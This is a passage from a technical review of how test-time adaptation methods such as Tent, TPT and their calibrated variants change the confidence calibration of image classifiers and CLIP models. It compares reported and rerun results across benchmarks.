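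Kim and colleagues also tested three methods that build on entropy minimization. EATA learns only from images whose predictions have low entropy, SAR adds protection against unstable updates, and ROID combines several techniques, including averaging model weights and favoring diverse predictions. They used a ResNeXt on CIFAR-100-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C NLL | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE | ImageNet-C NLL |
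|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 53.55% | 21.09% | 2.49 | 17.89% | 15.35% | 5.22 |
| EATA | 65.37% | 5.59% | 1.35 | 40.02% | 5.49% | 2.98 |
| SAR | 67.55% | 6.30% | 1.26 | 36.72% | 3.55% | 3.25 |
| Tent | 67.84% | 6.93% | 1.25 | 36.62% | 4.78% | 3.25 |
| ROID | 69.16% | 7.35% | 1.19 | 44.91% | 7.58% | 2.65 |

All four methods lowered ECE and NLL but remained overconfident by 2.6 to 7.4 points. On CIFAR-100-C, the more accurate an adapted model was, the higher its ECE. ROID was the most accurate method on both benchmarks. It was also the most overconfident and had the highest ECE, but it had the lowest NLL because it was right more often. A user who needs the most accurate answers would choose ROID, but one who plans to act only on answers above 90% confidence would have more reason to correct its confidence first.

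Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 14 points higher than the unadapted model's, but its mean confidence was almost identical (74.61% versus 74.63%). The most likely explanation is that the new normalization statistics lowered confidence and the entropy-minimization steps raised it again.

How much Tent improves calibration also depends on the starting model. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues report an ECE of 5.84% on ImageNet-C for an unadapted ResNet-50, against 15.35% in the table above, so Tent has far less miscalibration to correct.

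The type of network may also matter. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an ECE of 11.41% with a vision transformer, more than twice its ECE with ResNet-50. Vision transformers usually normalize each image separately, so they have no batch statistics to re-estimate and Tent only minimizes entropy.

### Other methods and other kinds of shift

Artificial corruption is only one kind of shift. Amin and Kim (2024), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms*, also tested changes of visual style and source. (UDA stands for unsupervised domain adaptation, which means adapting to new conditions without labels.) They used four collections:

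- **PACS** has seven classes of object, shown in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
- **Home Office** has 65 classes of everyday object, shown in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- **Digits** combines three datasets of handwritten or photographed numbers.
- **TinyImageNet-C** has 200 classes and the usual 15 corruptions.

For the first three, they trained a network on every domain except one and adapted it to the one left out. They compared Tent with ETA, a version of EATA, and with T3A. T3A has no entropy loss and takes no gradient steps. It stores the features of test images under the class the model predicts and classifies new images by comparing their features with the average for each class. The table gives the average ECE over the left-out domains.

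| Dataset and network | Unadapted | Tent | ETA | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small custom network | 30.14% | 26.17% | 26.98% | 27.13% |
| PACS, MobileNet | 11.10% | 10.79% | 10.11% | 11.60% |
| PACS, EfficientNet | 10.54% | 10.07% | 9.75% | 8.44% |
| Home Office, MobileNet | 24.24% | 24.12% | 23.95% | 33.51% |
| Home Office, EfficientNet | 19.79% | 21.05% | 21.80% | 26.67% |

Accuracy rose in all 15 combinations of method and test, while ECE fell in ten and rose in five. Some of the changes in ECE are too small to mean much. On Home Office with MobileNet, Tent and ETA changed ECE by less than 0.3 points, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.6. On the same dataset with EfficientNet, both methods made calibration worse by well more than the variation between runs.

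Amin and Kim use the term "over-certainty phenomenon" for the tendency of adaptation methods to miscalibrate the networks they adapt. Their figures support a weaker claim for Tent and ETA, which left most of the existing miscalibration in place and added to it in one test out of five. Amin and Kim acknowledge that lower entropy sometimes improved calibration, but argue that calibration could have been better still. Their evidence is a regularizer they propose, which softens the model's predictions. On Home Office with EfficientNet, it reduced ECE to about 7% with almost no change in accuracy, so most of the original error must have been overconfidence.

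T3A had the worst result in the table. On Home Office with MobileNet, it raised accuracy from 56.69% to 61.69%, but ECE rose by more than nine points and entropy fell to less than a quarter of its original value. T3A does not minimize entropy directly, but it became severely overconfident by building its class prototypes from its own predictions. On Digits it had the opposite effect, raising entropy from 0.44 to 1.87 and lowering ECE by three points.

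Filtering out uncertain images does not remove the feedback either. In Amin and Kim's experiments, ETA ignored images with an entropy above $0.4 \ln K$ for $K$ classes, or 2.76 for ImageNet. This threshold stays fixed while the model's predictions get sharper, so images that were too uncertain at the start can pass later without any new evidence about their class. ETA also has a second filter that limits the number of updates by skipping images similar to those it has already used.

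In *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, the published version of the work, Amin and Kim (2025) also measured negative log-likelihood (NLL). They report that their regularizer achieved the best NLL and ECE at about the same accuracy as the other methods.

Some years earlier, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* that entropy minimization "disrupts the model calibration on target data". They found that their method, AdaContrast, was better calibrated than SHOT, which combines entropy minimization with training on the model's own predicted labels. AdaContrast trains the network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, and it corrects each predicted label by a vote among similar images. The two methods differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show how much of SHOT's calibration error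 comes from the entropy loss. They also trained the original model with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to slightly more than 90% and so discourages extreme confidence before adaptation begins.

### Long streams and collapse

Accuracy itself can fall if adaptation goes on long enough. Press and colleagues attribute this to the drift of test-image clusters described in the first section. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps, using three collections of corrupted ImageNet images, and measured the silhouette score and the shift distance. The silhouette score is higher when each image lies close to its own cluster and far from the others. The shift distance is the average distance between the centers of the test clusters and the matching class averages of the training images.

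The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and after it had begun to fall. In the early phase, Press and colleagues found that larger rises in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70) and that the shift distance barely changed. In the later phase, the shift distance grew, and the more it grew, the more accuracy the model lost (correlation −0.79).

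Tight, well-separated clusters generally produce large differences between logits, and therefore high confidence, wherever the clusters lie. The entropy loss rewards that separation and has no term for the distance to the training images. Once accuracy begins to fall, confidence stays high or keeps rising, so the gap between them widens. The number of steps before accuracy peaks depends on the data, so an operator cannot fix a safe stopping point in advance.

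*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, cites LCoTTA, a 2025 method whose developers show in theory and in experiments that entropy minimization can degenerate.

The failure can take a long time to appear. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 256 batches with changing corruptions and no resets, and accuracy did not collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy on it was 76.37%, two points higher than when it first appeared. This is good evidence against early collapse, but calibration can change even when accuracy is stable. In the constant-noise experiment at the start of this section, calibration error rose steadily along the stream.

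Large update steps can cause failure much sooner. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that a larger learning rate raised EATA's average error from 50.8% to 77.0%, and the model collapsed in four of eight runs. The paper introduces SCALAR, which controls how often the model predicts each class over the stream. In a separate test under aggressive adaptation, SCALAR reduced ECE from 73% to 7% and NLL from 13.37 to 2.15.

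An NLL of 13.37 is far worse than the 6.91 a model would score by giving 1,000 classes equal probability. It means that the model typically gave the correct class a probability of less than two in a million. An ECE of 73% is ten times the highest value for any adapted model in Kim and colleagues' comparison of four methods. Ordinary online adaptation leaves a gap of several points between confidence and accuracy, but a collapsed model's confidence is almost useless for judging how often it is right.

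These situations are hard to tell apart without labels. If the model were calibrated, its mean confidence would be a good estimate of its accuracy, but the sharpening makes that estimate too high. Press and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how often predictions change. They adapt a model for 1,000 steps and count how many of 1,000 images switch to another class, giving more weight to images on which the model was initially confident. Many switches indicate poorly formed clusters and low accuracy. Over 23 datasets, the estimate was wrong by 5.75 points on average, about 30% less than the next best method. But the method estimates the accuracy of the model before adaptation, and its average error is about as large as the overconfidence that Kim and colleagues measured in working adapted models, so it is too coarse to detect a gap of that size.

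## Measurements on vision-language models

The unadapted networks in the previous section were very overconfident on corrupted images, so adaptation often improved their calibration. CLIP's zero-shot predictions are much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 4% to 5% on common benchmarks, so adaptation has little room to improve calibration. TPT resets after every image, so any change in CLIP's calibration comes from a single gradient step.

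### TPT

In 2024, Yoon and colleagues published what they call the first comprehensive study of calibration in CLIP prompt tuning. On eleven datasets with ViT-B/16, TPT raised accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0% and ECE from 4.43% to 11.6%. They also tested the smaller RN50 model and four variants of ImageNet: ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

| Model | Datasets | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
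|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Eleven datasets | 63.7%, 65.0% | 4.43%, 11.6% |
| RN50 | Eleven datasets | 55.9%, 57.7% | 5.61%, 11.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Four ImageNet variants | 57.2%, 59.9% | 5.04%, 12.0% |
| RN50 | Four ImageNet variants | 40.6%, 43.5% | 7.46%, 16.7% |

With ViT-B/16, ECE rose by more than ten points on flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images, but by less than two on Cars, Pets and Food101, and it fell on Caltech101. Part of the difference comes from accuracy, which limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 94% of the time, as on Caltech101, can be overconfident by at most six points on average, while one that is right 23% of the time, as on aircraft, can be overconfident by up to 77. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference. It was between 65% and 69% on both Cars and flowers, yet ECE rose by 0.9 points on Cars and 10.5 on flowers.

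Three other groups have since repeated the measurement with the same model and eleven datasets. Liang and colleagues found that TPT raised average ECE from 4.33% to 11.30%. Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *SoC*, report a rise from 4.2% to 11.2%. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, report a smaller rise, from 4.27% to 9.31%.

The groups disagree about individual datasets where the effect is small. On Pets, TPT raised ECE from 4.45% to 5.50% in Liang and colleagues' runs but lowered it from 4.45% to 2.73% in Jiang and colleagues'. On Cars, it raised ECE by 0.7 points in the first and lowered it by 2.6 in the second. Random variation can't explain this, because the standard deviation of TPT's ECE across Liang and colleagues' three seeds was at most 0.10 points on these two datasets. The disagreement probably comes from differences in implementation.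 It weakens the earlier comparison of ViT-B/16 and RN50 on Pets and Cars, since TPT improved calibration on both datasets in Jiang and colleagues' runs even with ViT-B/16.

Liang and colleagues also measured the Brier score and class-wise ECE. TPT worsened the Brier score from 14.19% to 16.41% on the eleven datasets and from 17.16% to 19.75% on the ImageNet variants, so the deterioration isn't an artifact of how ECE bins predictions. Class-wise ECE, which averages the calibration gap over all classes instead of using only the predicted one, hardly changed (1.03% to 1.05%). But most classes get almost no probability on any given image, so that average mostly reflects predictions that TPT could not change much.

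### Other adaptation methods

TPT is one of many ways to adapt CLIP, and papers that introduce new methods often test them under different conditions. Sheng and colleagues ran eight episodic and seven online methods on 15 datasets under one protocol. Every method started from the same CLIP model and the template "a photo of a", and used the settings its developers recommend. Online methods processed the images one at a time in a fixed order. The team reported ECE, computed with 20 bins, for eleven of the methods. They left out ZERO, for example, because it outputs a class without a confidence.

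All eleven raised the average ECE, both on ten specialized datasets and on ImageNet with its four variants. The table gives results for nine of them on the ImageNet group, using CLIP's RN50 model.

| Method | What it does | Minimizes entropy | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | No | 44.19% | 6.07% |
| TDA | Refines predictions with a store of earlier images | No | 45.78% | 11.53% |
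| R-TPT | Tunes the prompt on each view's entropy separately | Yes | 47.02% | 15.58% |
| TPT | Tunes the prompt on the entropy of the average view | Yes | 47.21% | 16.44% |
| DMN | Builds a second classifier from earlier images | No | 47.69% | 20.15% |
| MTA | Combines the image features of the views, with weights | No | 47.19% | 20.95% |
| BoostAdapter | Stores earlier images and selected views of the current one | No | 48.07% | 25.00% |
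| RLCF | Tunes the model by reinforcement learning, with CLIP supplying the reward | No | 47.38% | 28.81% |
| TPS | Shifts the text features, using TPT's loss | Yes | 47.03% | 36.50% |
| ECALP | Spreads labels over a graph of images and class descriptions | No | 46.06% | 52.95% |

Six of the nine methods don't minimize entropy, and five of those six had a higher ECE than TPT. ECALP had the highest ECE, almost nine times that of zero-shot CLIP, and gained less than two points of accuracy over it. A version of DMN that doesn't use altered copies of the image raised accuracy by 0.4 points and ECE by almost 20 points.

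Entropy minimization is therefore only one of several causes of overconfidence in adapted CLIP models. Anything that widens the gaps between logits raises confidence, with or without an entropy loss. In the earlier example, CLIP's logits were 27, 26 and 25 and its confidence was 67%. If a method adds 1 to the top logit because similar images earlier in the stream received that label, confidence rises to 84% and the answer stays the same. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant also leaves every answer unchanged, so a developer who chooses settings by accuracy won't see that the scale is far too large.

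The entropy loss doesn't determine how much calibration worsens either. TPS uses the same loss as TPT and was about equally accurate, but its ECE was more than twice as high. The main difference is that TPS moves the text features directly, while TPT can only move them by changing four prompt vectors. TTL, another entropy-based method, adjusts small matrices added to the image encoder. With ViT-B/16, Liang and colleagues measured an ECE of 28.60% for TTL on eleven datasets, compared with 16.79% for TPS and 11.30% for TPT, and TTL was the least accurate of the three. All three raise confidence for the reason derived in the second section, but the size of the increase depends on which parameters the method can change and how strongly it changes them.

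Sheng and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to overconfidence. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but some of the values are too large for underconfidence alone to explain. On ImageNet-A, ECALP had an accuracy of 22.29% and an ECE of 75.79%. Underconfidence can account for at most 22.29 points of that ECE, because confidence can't fall below accuracy by more than the accuracy itself, so at least 53 points must come from overconfidence. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 98%. Under the same assumption, mean confidence was about 43% for zero-shot CLIP, 58% for TPT and 85% for TPS, and none of the three had an accuracy above 29%.

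ECALP was not the worst everywhere. On satellite images, where zero-shot CLIP's ECE was 14.76%, ECALP had the lowest of any method at 12.18%.

### Images whose predicted class stays the same

Adaptation changes some of a model's answers and also changes its confidence in answers that stay the same, so an average over a whole dataset mixes the two effects. To separate them, Jiang and colleagues compared zero-shot and adapted CLIP (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet-A, keeping only the images for which both predicted the same class. Accuracy on these images is the same before and after adaptation, so any change in ECE must come from confidence. They ran this analysis on TPT, TPS, TDA and DPE, an online method that maintains average text and image features for each class.

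| Method | Images with the same class | Change in mean confidence | Change in entropy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.85% | +12.90 points | −0.498 | +10.50 points |
| TPS | 65.89% | +29.74 points | −1.279 | +20.34 points |
| TDA | 89.93% | +8.78 points | −0.347 | +8.59 points |
| DPE | 61.21% | +29.48 points | −1.209 | +19.18 points |

This is the most direct evidence that adaptation can damage calibration by sharpening alone. TDA takes no gradient steps and has no entropy loss, yet the entropy of its predictions also fell. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because each method leaves the predicted class unchanged on a different set of images. The images whose class TPS and DPE left unchanged may well be the easier ones.

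ECE rose by less than confidence in every row, and the difference was more than nine points for TPS and DPE. Zero-shot CLIP must therefore have been underconfident on some of these images, because if it had been overconfident in every bin, ECE would have risen by at least as much as confidence. Part of the added confidence corrected this underconfidence, and the rest made the model overconfident.

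Jiang and colleagues also found that, across datasets and methods, larger drops in entropy went with larger increases in ECE. For each combination of dataset and method, they averaged the change in entropy relative to zero-shot CLIP and divided it by $\log K$ to make datasets with different numbers of classes comparable. They then grouped ImageNet-A images by how much their entropy had changed. For every method, among images whose entropy fell, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened more where entropy fell further. They found no consistent relationship among the other images.

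This association doesn't prove that the fall in entropy caused the rise in ECE. A large fall in entropy nearly always comes with a large rise in confidence, so ECE in an overconfident model has to rise unless accuracy rises as much, whatever made the predictions sharper. Dataset difficulty could also produce the pattern. CLIP tends to be uncertain on hard images, so their entropy can fall further, and its low accuracy on them allows greater overconfidence.

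Jiang and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They raised the temperature of predictions whose entropy had fallen until a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the lost entropy was recovered, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. On DTD and ImageNetV2, ECE fell at every step for every method they tested. Excess sharpness therefore caused much of the calibration error on those datasets, although the experiment doesn't show which part of each method produced the sharpness. A later section covers the correction they built on this result, along with other rescaling methods.

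Sharpening improved calibration on Caltech101, where Jiang and colleagues' reliability diagram shows that zero-shot CLIP is underconfident in most bins. The second section could only infer this underconfidence from ECE values, and the diagram confirms it for ViT-B/16. DPE raised confidence and cut ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%. Of the five methods Jiang and colleagues tested on this dataset, only TPS made calibration worse.

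### Replacing the adapted confidence

If TPT's problem is its confidence and not its answers, replacing that confidence with a better one should solve most of it. Liang and colleagues tested this on ViT-B/16. For each image, they kept the class TPT predicted but replaced TPT's confidence with zero-shot CLIP's confidence in its own prediction.

The replacement sharply reduced ECE from TPT's averages of 11.30% on eleven datasets and 11.90% on the four ImageNet variants. The resulting ECE was also lower than that of C-TPT, a version of TPT designed for better calibration, which averaged 5.23% and 6.67%. Other calibrated versions of TPT had slightly lower ECE still.

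The result was fairly predictable, because zero-shot CLIP was already known to be well calibrated on the eleven datasets and TPT raised accuracy on them by only 1.2 points. If TPT had changed no answers, the replacement would have restored zero-shot CLIP's ECE exactly. The test still shows that the changed answers did not cause most of the extra ECE, because they remained after the replacement. It does not explain why TPT's confidence rose.

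The replacement is also inconsistent when TPT changes the answer. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 35%, and TPT switches to "cat". The procedure then reports "cat" with the 45% confidence that CLIP had assigned to "dog". Liang and colleagues suspect this is why the replacement did slightly worse than the best versions of TPT, and they then developed a rescaling method that avoids the mismatch.

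Substituting zero-shot CLIP's confidence for TPT's also works only as well as zero-shot CLIP is calibrated. With RN50 on ImageNet-A, zero-shot CLIP had an accuracy of 21.87% and an ECE of 21.24%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was the sum of the two, about 43%. TPT's accuracy was 26.51%, so the substitution would still leave an ECE of at least 16.6%. TPT's own ECE was 30.96%, so the substitution could roughly halve the error, but the predictions would still be poorly calibrated.

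### Model size, model family and starting prompt

A larger model does not avoid the problem. Fillioux and colleagues ran TPT on eleven datasets with ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. The table also includes Liang and colleagues' results for RN50 and SigLIP, a CLIP-like model trained with a sigmoid loss instead of a softmax loss.

| Model | Accuracy before and after TPT | ECE before and after TPT |
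|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 56.0%, 58.1% | 5.4%, 11.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 63.9%, 65.2% | 4.2%, 11.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.1%, 72.0% | 5.1%, 14.9% |
| SigLIP | 74.1%, 74.4% | 5.1%, 7.2% |

ViT-L/14 gained less accuracy from TPT than ViT-B/16 did, and its ECE rose by almost ten points, compared with seven for ViT-B/16. On aircraft, its accuracy rose by 1.9 points while its ECE went from 10.3% to 28.8%. On satellite images, its accuracy fell from 55.0% to 51.9% and its ECE rose from 6.9% to 25.8%. On the four ImageNet variants, accuracy improved by 2.9 points and average ECE rose from 4.4% to 14.2%. Two sizes of one architecture are too few to establish that TPT harms larger models more, and RN50, the least accurate CLIP model in the table, had about the same ECE after TPT as ViT-B/16.

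SigLIP lost much less calibration. Its high accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason, because ViT-L/14 is almost as accurate and had the worst result. TPT also improved SigLIP's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the simplest explanation is that the same kind of step changes SigLIP's predictions less, which limits both the accuracy gain and the calibration loss.

The wording of the starting prompt affects calibration after TPT about as much as the choice of CLIP model does. Liang and colleagues ran TPT with ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet variants, starting from seven templates. Zero-shot ECE was between 4.2% and 6.5%. After TPT it ranged from 12.1% for "a bad photo of a" to 19.3% for "a high contrast photo of a", while accuracy varied by only 2.3 points. Starting from a prompt trained on labeled images doesn't reliably help. With prompts from CoOp, a method that learns one shared prompt for all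 images, TPT's ECE on the eleven datasets was 17.46%, compared with 11.30% from "a photo of a", but Yoon and colleagues' runs with CoCoOp prompts, described earlier, ended with an average of only 4.35%.

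## Spreading out the class descriptions during prompt tuning

TPT can change CLIP's confidence only by moving the text features, so several methods keep its entropy loss and add a second term that controls where those features move. This term needs no labels because text features depend only on the class names and the prompt.

### Templates with similar accuracy and different calibration

Yoon and colleagues got the idea from classifying images with unadapted CLIP. They tried 80 hand-written templates and saw that templates with similar accuracy could have very different ECEs. The image vector doesn't depend on the template, so the difference had to come from the text features. In *A-TPT*, Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025) give figures for five templates on Caltech101 with the RN50 model. The last column is the angle between a class's text feature and its nearest neighbor, averaged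 over the classes.

| Template | Accuracy | ECE | Angle to nearest class (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a {class}" | 83.2% | 5.66% | 0.643 |
| "this is a photo of {class}" | 82.4% | 6.15% | 0.622 |
| "a toy {class}" | 82.8% | 6.65% | 0.600 |
| "there are {class} objects" | 81.1% | 9.25% | 0.543 |
| "the nearest shape in this image is {class}" | 80.1% | 10.84% | 0.461 |

ECE rises as neighboring classes get closer. Accuracy also falls by about three points from the first row to the last, but ECE rises by more than five, so lower accuracy probably explains only part of the increase. Yoon and colleagues suggest that long, descriptive wording keeps the text features from ending up near their class names.

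To measure the spread, they take the average of the $K$ text features, $\bar{t} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k t_k$, and then the average distance of the features from it. They call this the average text feature dispersion (ATFD):

$$\text{ATFD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \bar{t} - t_k \rVert_2$$

On each dataset, they kept only the templates whose accuracy was within 3% of the best one and compared dispersion with ECE. The correlation averaged −0.70 for RN50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16, so dispersion accounts for roughly half of the variation in ECE among these templates. This does not establish that spreading out the features of a given prompt would lower its ECE, because the wording could affect both.

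### C-TPT

C-TPT, the method that Yoon and colleagues built on this correlation, subtracts the dispersion from TPT's loss, so gradient descent increases it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda \cdot \text{ATFD}$$

C-TPT otherwise follows TPT's procedure, including the single gradient step per image. The weight $\lambda$, which Yoon and colleagues fixed at 50, sets how much dispersion counts relative to entropy.

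These methods use AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step that estimate is the gradient's own size, so every parameter moves by about the learning rate (0.005), regardless of its gradient's size. With a single step, a larger $\lambda$ therefore changes the direction in which the prompt moves but hardly changes the distance. Once the dispersion term dominates, the entropy loss has little influence on the result.

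With ViT-B/16 on eleven datasets, C-TPT lowered TPT's average ECE from 11.6% to 5.13%, and accuracy went from 65.0% to 64.8%. With RN50, ECE fell from 11.7% to 6.20% at almost the same accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP still had lower ECE on both models, at 4.43% and 5.61%. On the four ImageNet variants, C-TPT lowered ECE from 12.0% to 5.82% with ViT-B/16, but only from 16.7% to 12.1% with RN50, which had an ECE of 7.46% without adaptation.

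### Separating individual pairs of classes

Average dispersion has a weakness that follows from its formula. For vectors of length one, the mean squared distance from the centroid equals

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)(1 - \bar{s})$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the cosine similarity averaged over all pairs of classes. ATFD uses the distance instead of its square, but it is still essentially a measure of the average similarity and is insensitive to individual pairs. Take four vectors in a plane, two pointing north and two pointing south. Their centroid is at the origin and their dispersion is 1, the maximum, even though each vector coincides with another. Four vectors pointing north, east, south and west have the same dispersion.

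Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, therefore penalize every pair. Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows are the text features. Each entry of $EE^\top$ is the cosine similarity of two classes, and the entries on the diagonal are 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} + \lambda \lVert EE^\top - I \rVert_2^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The added term is zero when all the classes are at right angles to one another. In support, Sharifdeen and colleagues split the images of a flower dataset by how similar the text features were after TPT. ECE was 15.97% in the half with more similar features and 9.45% in the other half. O-TPT reduced these to 4.75% and 3.80%. However, TPT's accuracy was 62.8% in the first half and 79.1% in the second, so the first half was also harder, which leaves more room for overconfidence.

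Ahamed and colleagues object that right angles are sometimes impossible. The text features of ViT-B/16 have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 of them can be mutually perpendicular, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Their method, A-TPT, instead pushes each class away from its nearest neighbor. With $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between the features of classes $i$ and $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TPT}} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min_{j \neq i} \theta_{ij}$$

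The idea comes from the Tammes problem in geometry, which is to place points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible.

The argument about dimensions is correct, but it matters less in practice because one step on the prompt does not bring the features near a right angle. In Ahamed and colleagues' Caltech101 examples, the average angle to the nearest class after A-TPT was 36 to 38 degrees (0.63 to 0.66 radians). When Liang and colleagues reran both methods on ViT-B/16, O-TPT had a slightly lower ECE than A-TPT on ImageNet (2.03% against 2.38%), although by that argument it should do worse there. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which have the same 1,000 classes, A-TPT's ECE was lower by 0.6 and 0.9 points.

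### Sparing related classes

Some classes should have similar text features. EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset with ten land-use classes, has separate classes for annual and permanent crop land. Fillioux and colleagues show an image of annual crop land that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies, but with low confidence because the two descriptions are similar. O-TPT pushes the two text features apart and gives the same wrong answer with high confidence.

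Their method, SoC, replaces the squared similarity with a Huber penalty, which is quadratic for small values and linear for large ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Huber}}(s) = \begin{cases} \frac{s^2}{2} & \text{if } s \le \delta \\ \delta\left(s - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) & \text{if } s > \delta \end{cases}$$

SoC rescales the similarities to run from 0 to 1 before applying the penalty, then averages the penalty over all pairs and adds it to TPT's loss with a weight of 30. Above the threshold $\delta$, the penalty's slope is constant, so the push on a pair no longer grows with its similarity.

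The choice of $\delta$ makes SoC more like C-TPT than it appears from the formula. Fillioux and colleagues set $\delta$ at the 20th percentile of the similarities, so the linear part of the penalty covers 80% of all pairs. For those pairs, ignoring the rescaling, minimizing the penalty is the same as minimizing the average similarity, which is nearly what C-TPT does by maximizing dispersion. SoC therefore pushes related classes, such as annual and permanent crop land, apart as strongly as most other pairs, whereas O-TPT's penalty grows faster for similar pairs.

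SoC (Fillioux et al.) argues that O-TPT pushes hardest on the most similar classes, whereas A-TPT (Ahamed et al.) argues that the push fades when two classes nearly coincide. Each criticism fits a different part of the same penalty curve. For two features at an angle $\theta$, O-TPT's penalty is proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, whose slope with respect to the angle is $-\sin 2\theta$. The push is therefore strongest at 45 degrees and disappears at 0 and 90.

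Fillioux and colleagues get a different answer because their calculation lets the features change length. When two nearly parallel vectors repel each other, they mostly shorten and turn only a little. They estimate that a small step $\eta$ changes a similarity $s$ by $-4\eta s$. Once the vectors are scaled back to length one, the change is $-4\eta s(1 - s^2)$, about a tenth as much at a similarity of 0.95. But at the angles in the Caltech101 table, O-TPT's push is between 80% and 96% of its maximum, so the weakening that concerns Ahamed and colleagues would barely affect those classes.

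### Reported results and reruns

The next table shows average accuracy and ECE on the eleven datasets with ViT-B/16. In the first column of results, the first two rows come from Yoon and colleagues and the rest from each method's own paper.

| Method | Original paper | Fillioux and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.7%, 4.43% | 63.9%, 4.2% | 63.95%, 4.33% |
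| TPT | 65.0%, 11.6% | 65.2%, 11.2% | 65.19%, 11.30% |
| C-TPT | 64.8%, 5.13% | 64.6%, 5.0% | 64.57%, 5.23% |
| O-TPT | 64.41%, 4.23% | 64.0%, 4.8% | 64.05%, 4.77% |
| A-TPT | 64.92%, 2.61% | not tested | 64.12%, 4.33% |
| SoC | 64.6%, 4.3% | (original) | 63.95%, 4.31% |

In every run, the added terms remove most of the calibration error that TPT introduces. In Liang and colleagues' runs, TPT added seven points of ECE to zero-shot CLIP, and the four methods removed six to seven of those points.

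The stronger claim, that regularized prompt tuning is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP, has not held up as well. Sharifdeen and colleagues report an ECE of 4.21% for O-TPT and 4.43% for zero-shot CLIP. This lead depended on a matrix operation called a Householder transformation, without which O-TPT's ECE was 4.45%. In both reruns, O-TPT's ECE was about half a point higher than zero-shot CLIP's.

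A-TPT has the largest gap between reported and rerun results. Ahamed and colleagues report an average ECE of 2.61%, well below zero-shot CLIP. Liang and colleagues ran the official code with three random seeds and got 4.33%, the same as zero-shot CLIP. The largest differences were on textures (4.76% reported, 8.49% rerun), satellite images (3.92%, 7.11%) and aircraft (3.14%, 6.25%). These differences are far too large to come from random seeds, since the standard deviation in the rerun was at most 0.31 points on any dataset.

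For SoC, the two papers agree on ECE but disagree on accuracy. SoC also looks much better than O-TPT and C-TPT on the larger ViT-L/14, where Fillioux and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.4%, against 7.7% for O-TPT, 10.0% for C-TPT and 5.1% for zero-shot CLIP. They kept the published $\lambda$ for C-TPT and O-TPT, whose developers had worked with RN50 and ViT-B/16, so the older methods might have done better with a weight suited to the larger model. About half of SoC's lead over O-TPT comes from EuroSAT, where SoC's ECE was 3.2% and O-TPT's was 17.7%. On the other ten datasets, the average lead is 1.2 points.

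The Brier score is less favorable to all four methods. On the eleven datasets, Liang and colleagues measured 14.20% for SoC, 14.48% for A-TPT, 14.58% for O-TPT and 14.84% for C-TPT, compared with 14.19% for zero-shot CLIP and 16.41% for TPT. The added terms reverse most of the increase in Brier score that TPT causes, but none of them improves on zero-shot CLIP.

### The accuracy cost

TPT is meant to raise accuracy, so it matters how much of its gain remains when the class descriptions are spread out. In Liang and colleagues' runs with ViT-B/16, TPT raised accuracy over zero-shot CLIP by 1.24 points on the eleven datasets and by 3.52 points on the four ImageNet variants.

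| Method | Share of the gain kept, eleven datasets | Share of the gain kept, ImageNet variants | ECE on ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 100% | 100% | 11.90% |
| C-TPT | 50% | 58% | 6.67% |
| A-TPT | 14% | 28% | 4.34% |
| O-TPT | 8% | 8% | 4.97% |
| SoC | 0% | 26% | 4.87% |

Of the four regularized methods, C-TPT keeps the most accuracy but has the highest ECE. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge accuracy losses in some cases, typically under 1–2%, and describe them as acceptable where calibration matters. Yoon and colleagues aimed to keep the loss within 1%. These losses are small relative to CLIP's total accuracy, but TPT's whole gain on the eleven datasets is only a little over one point.

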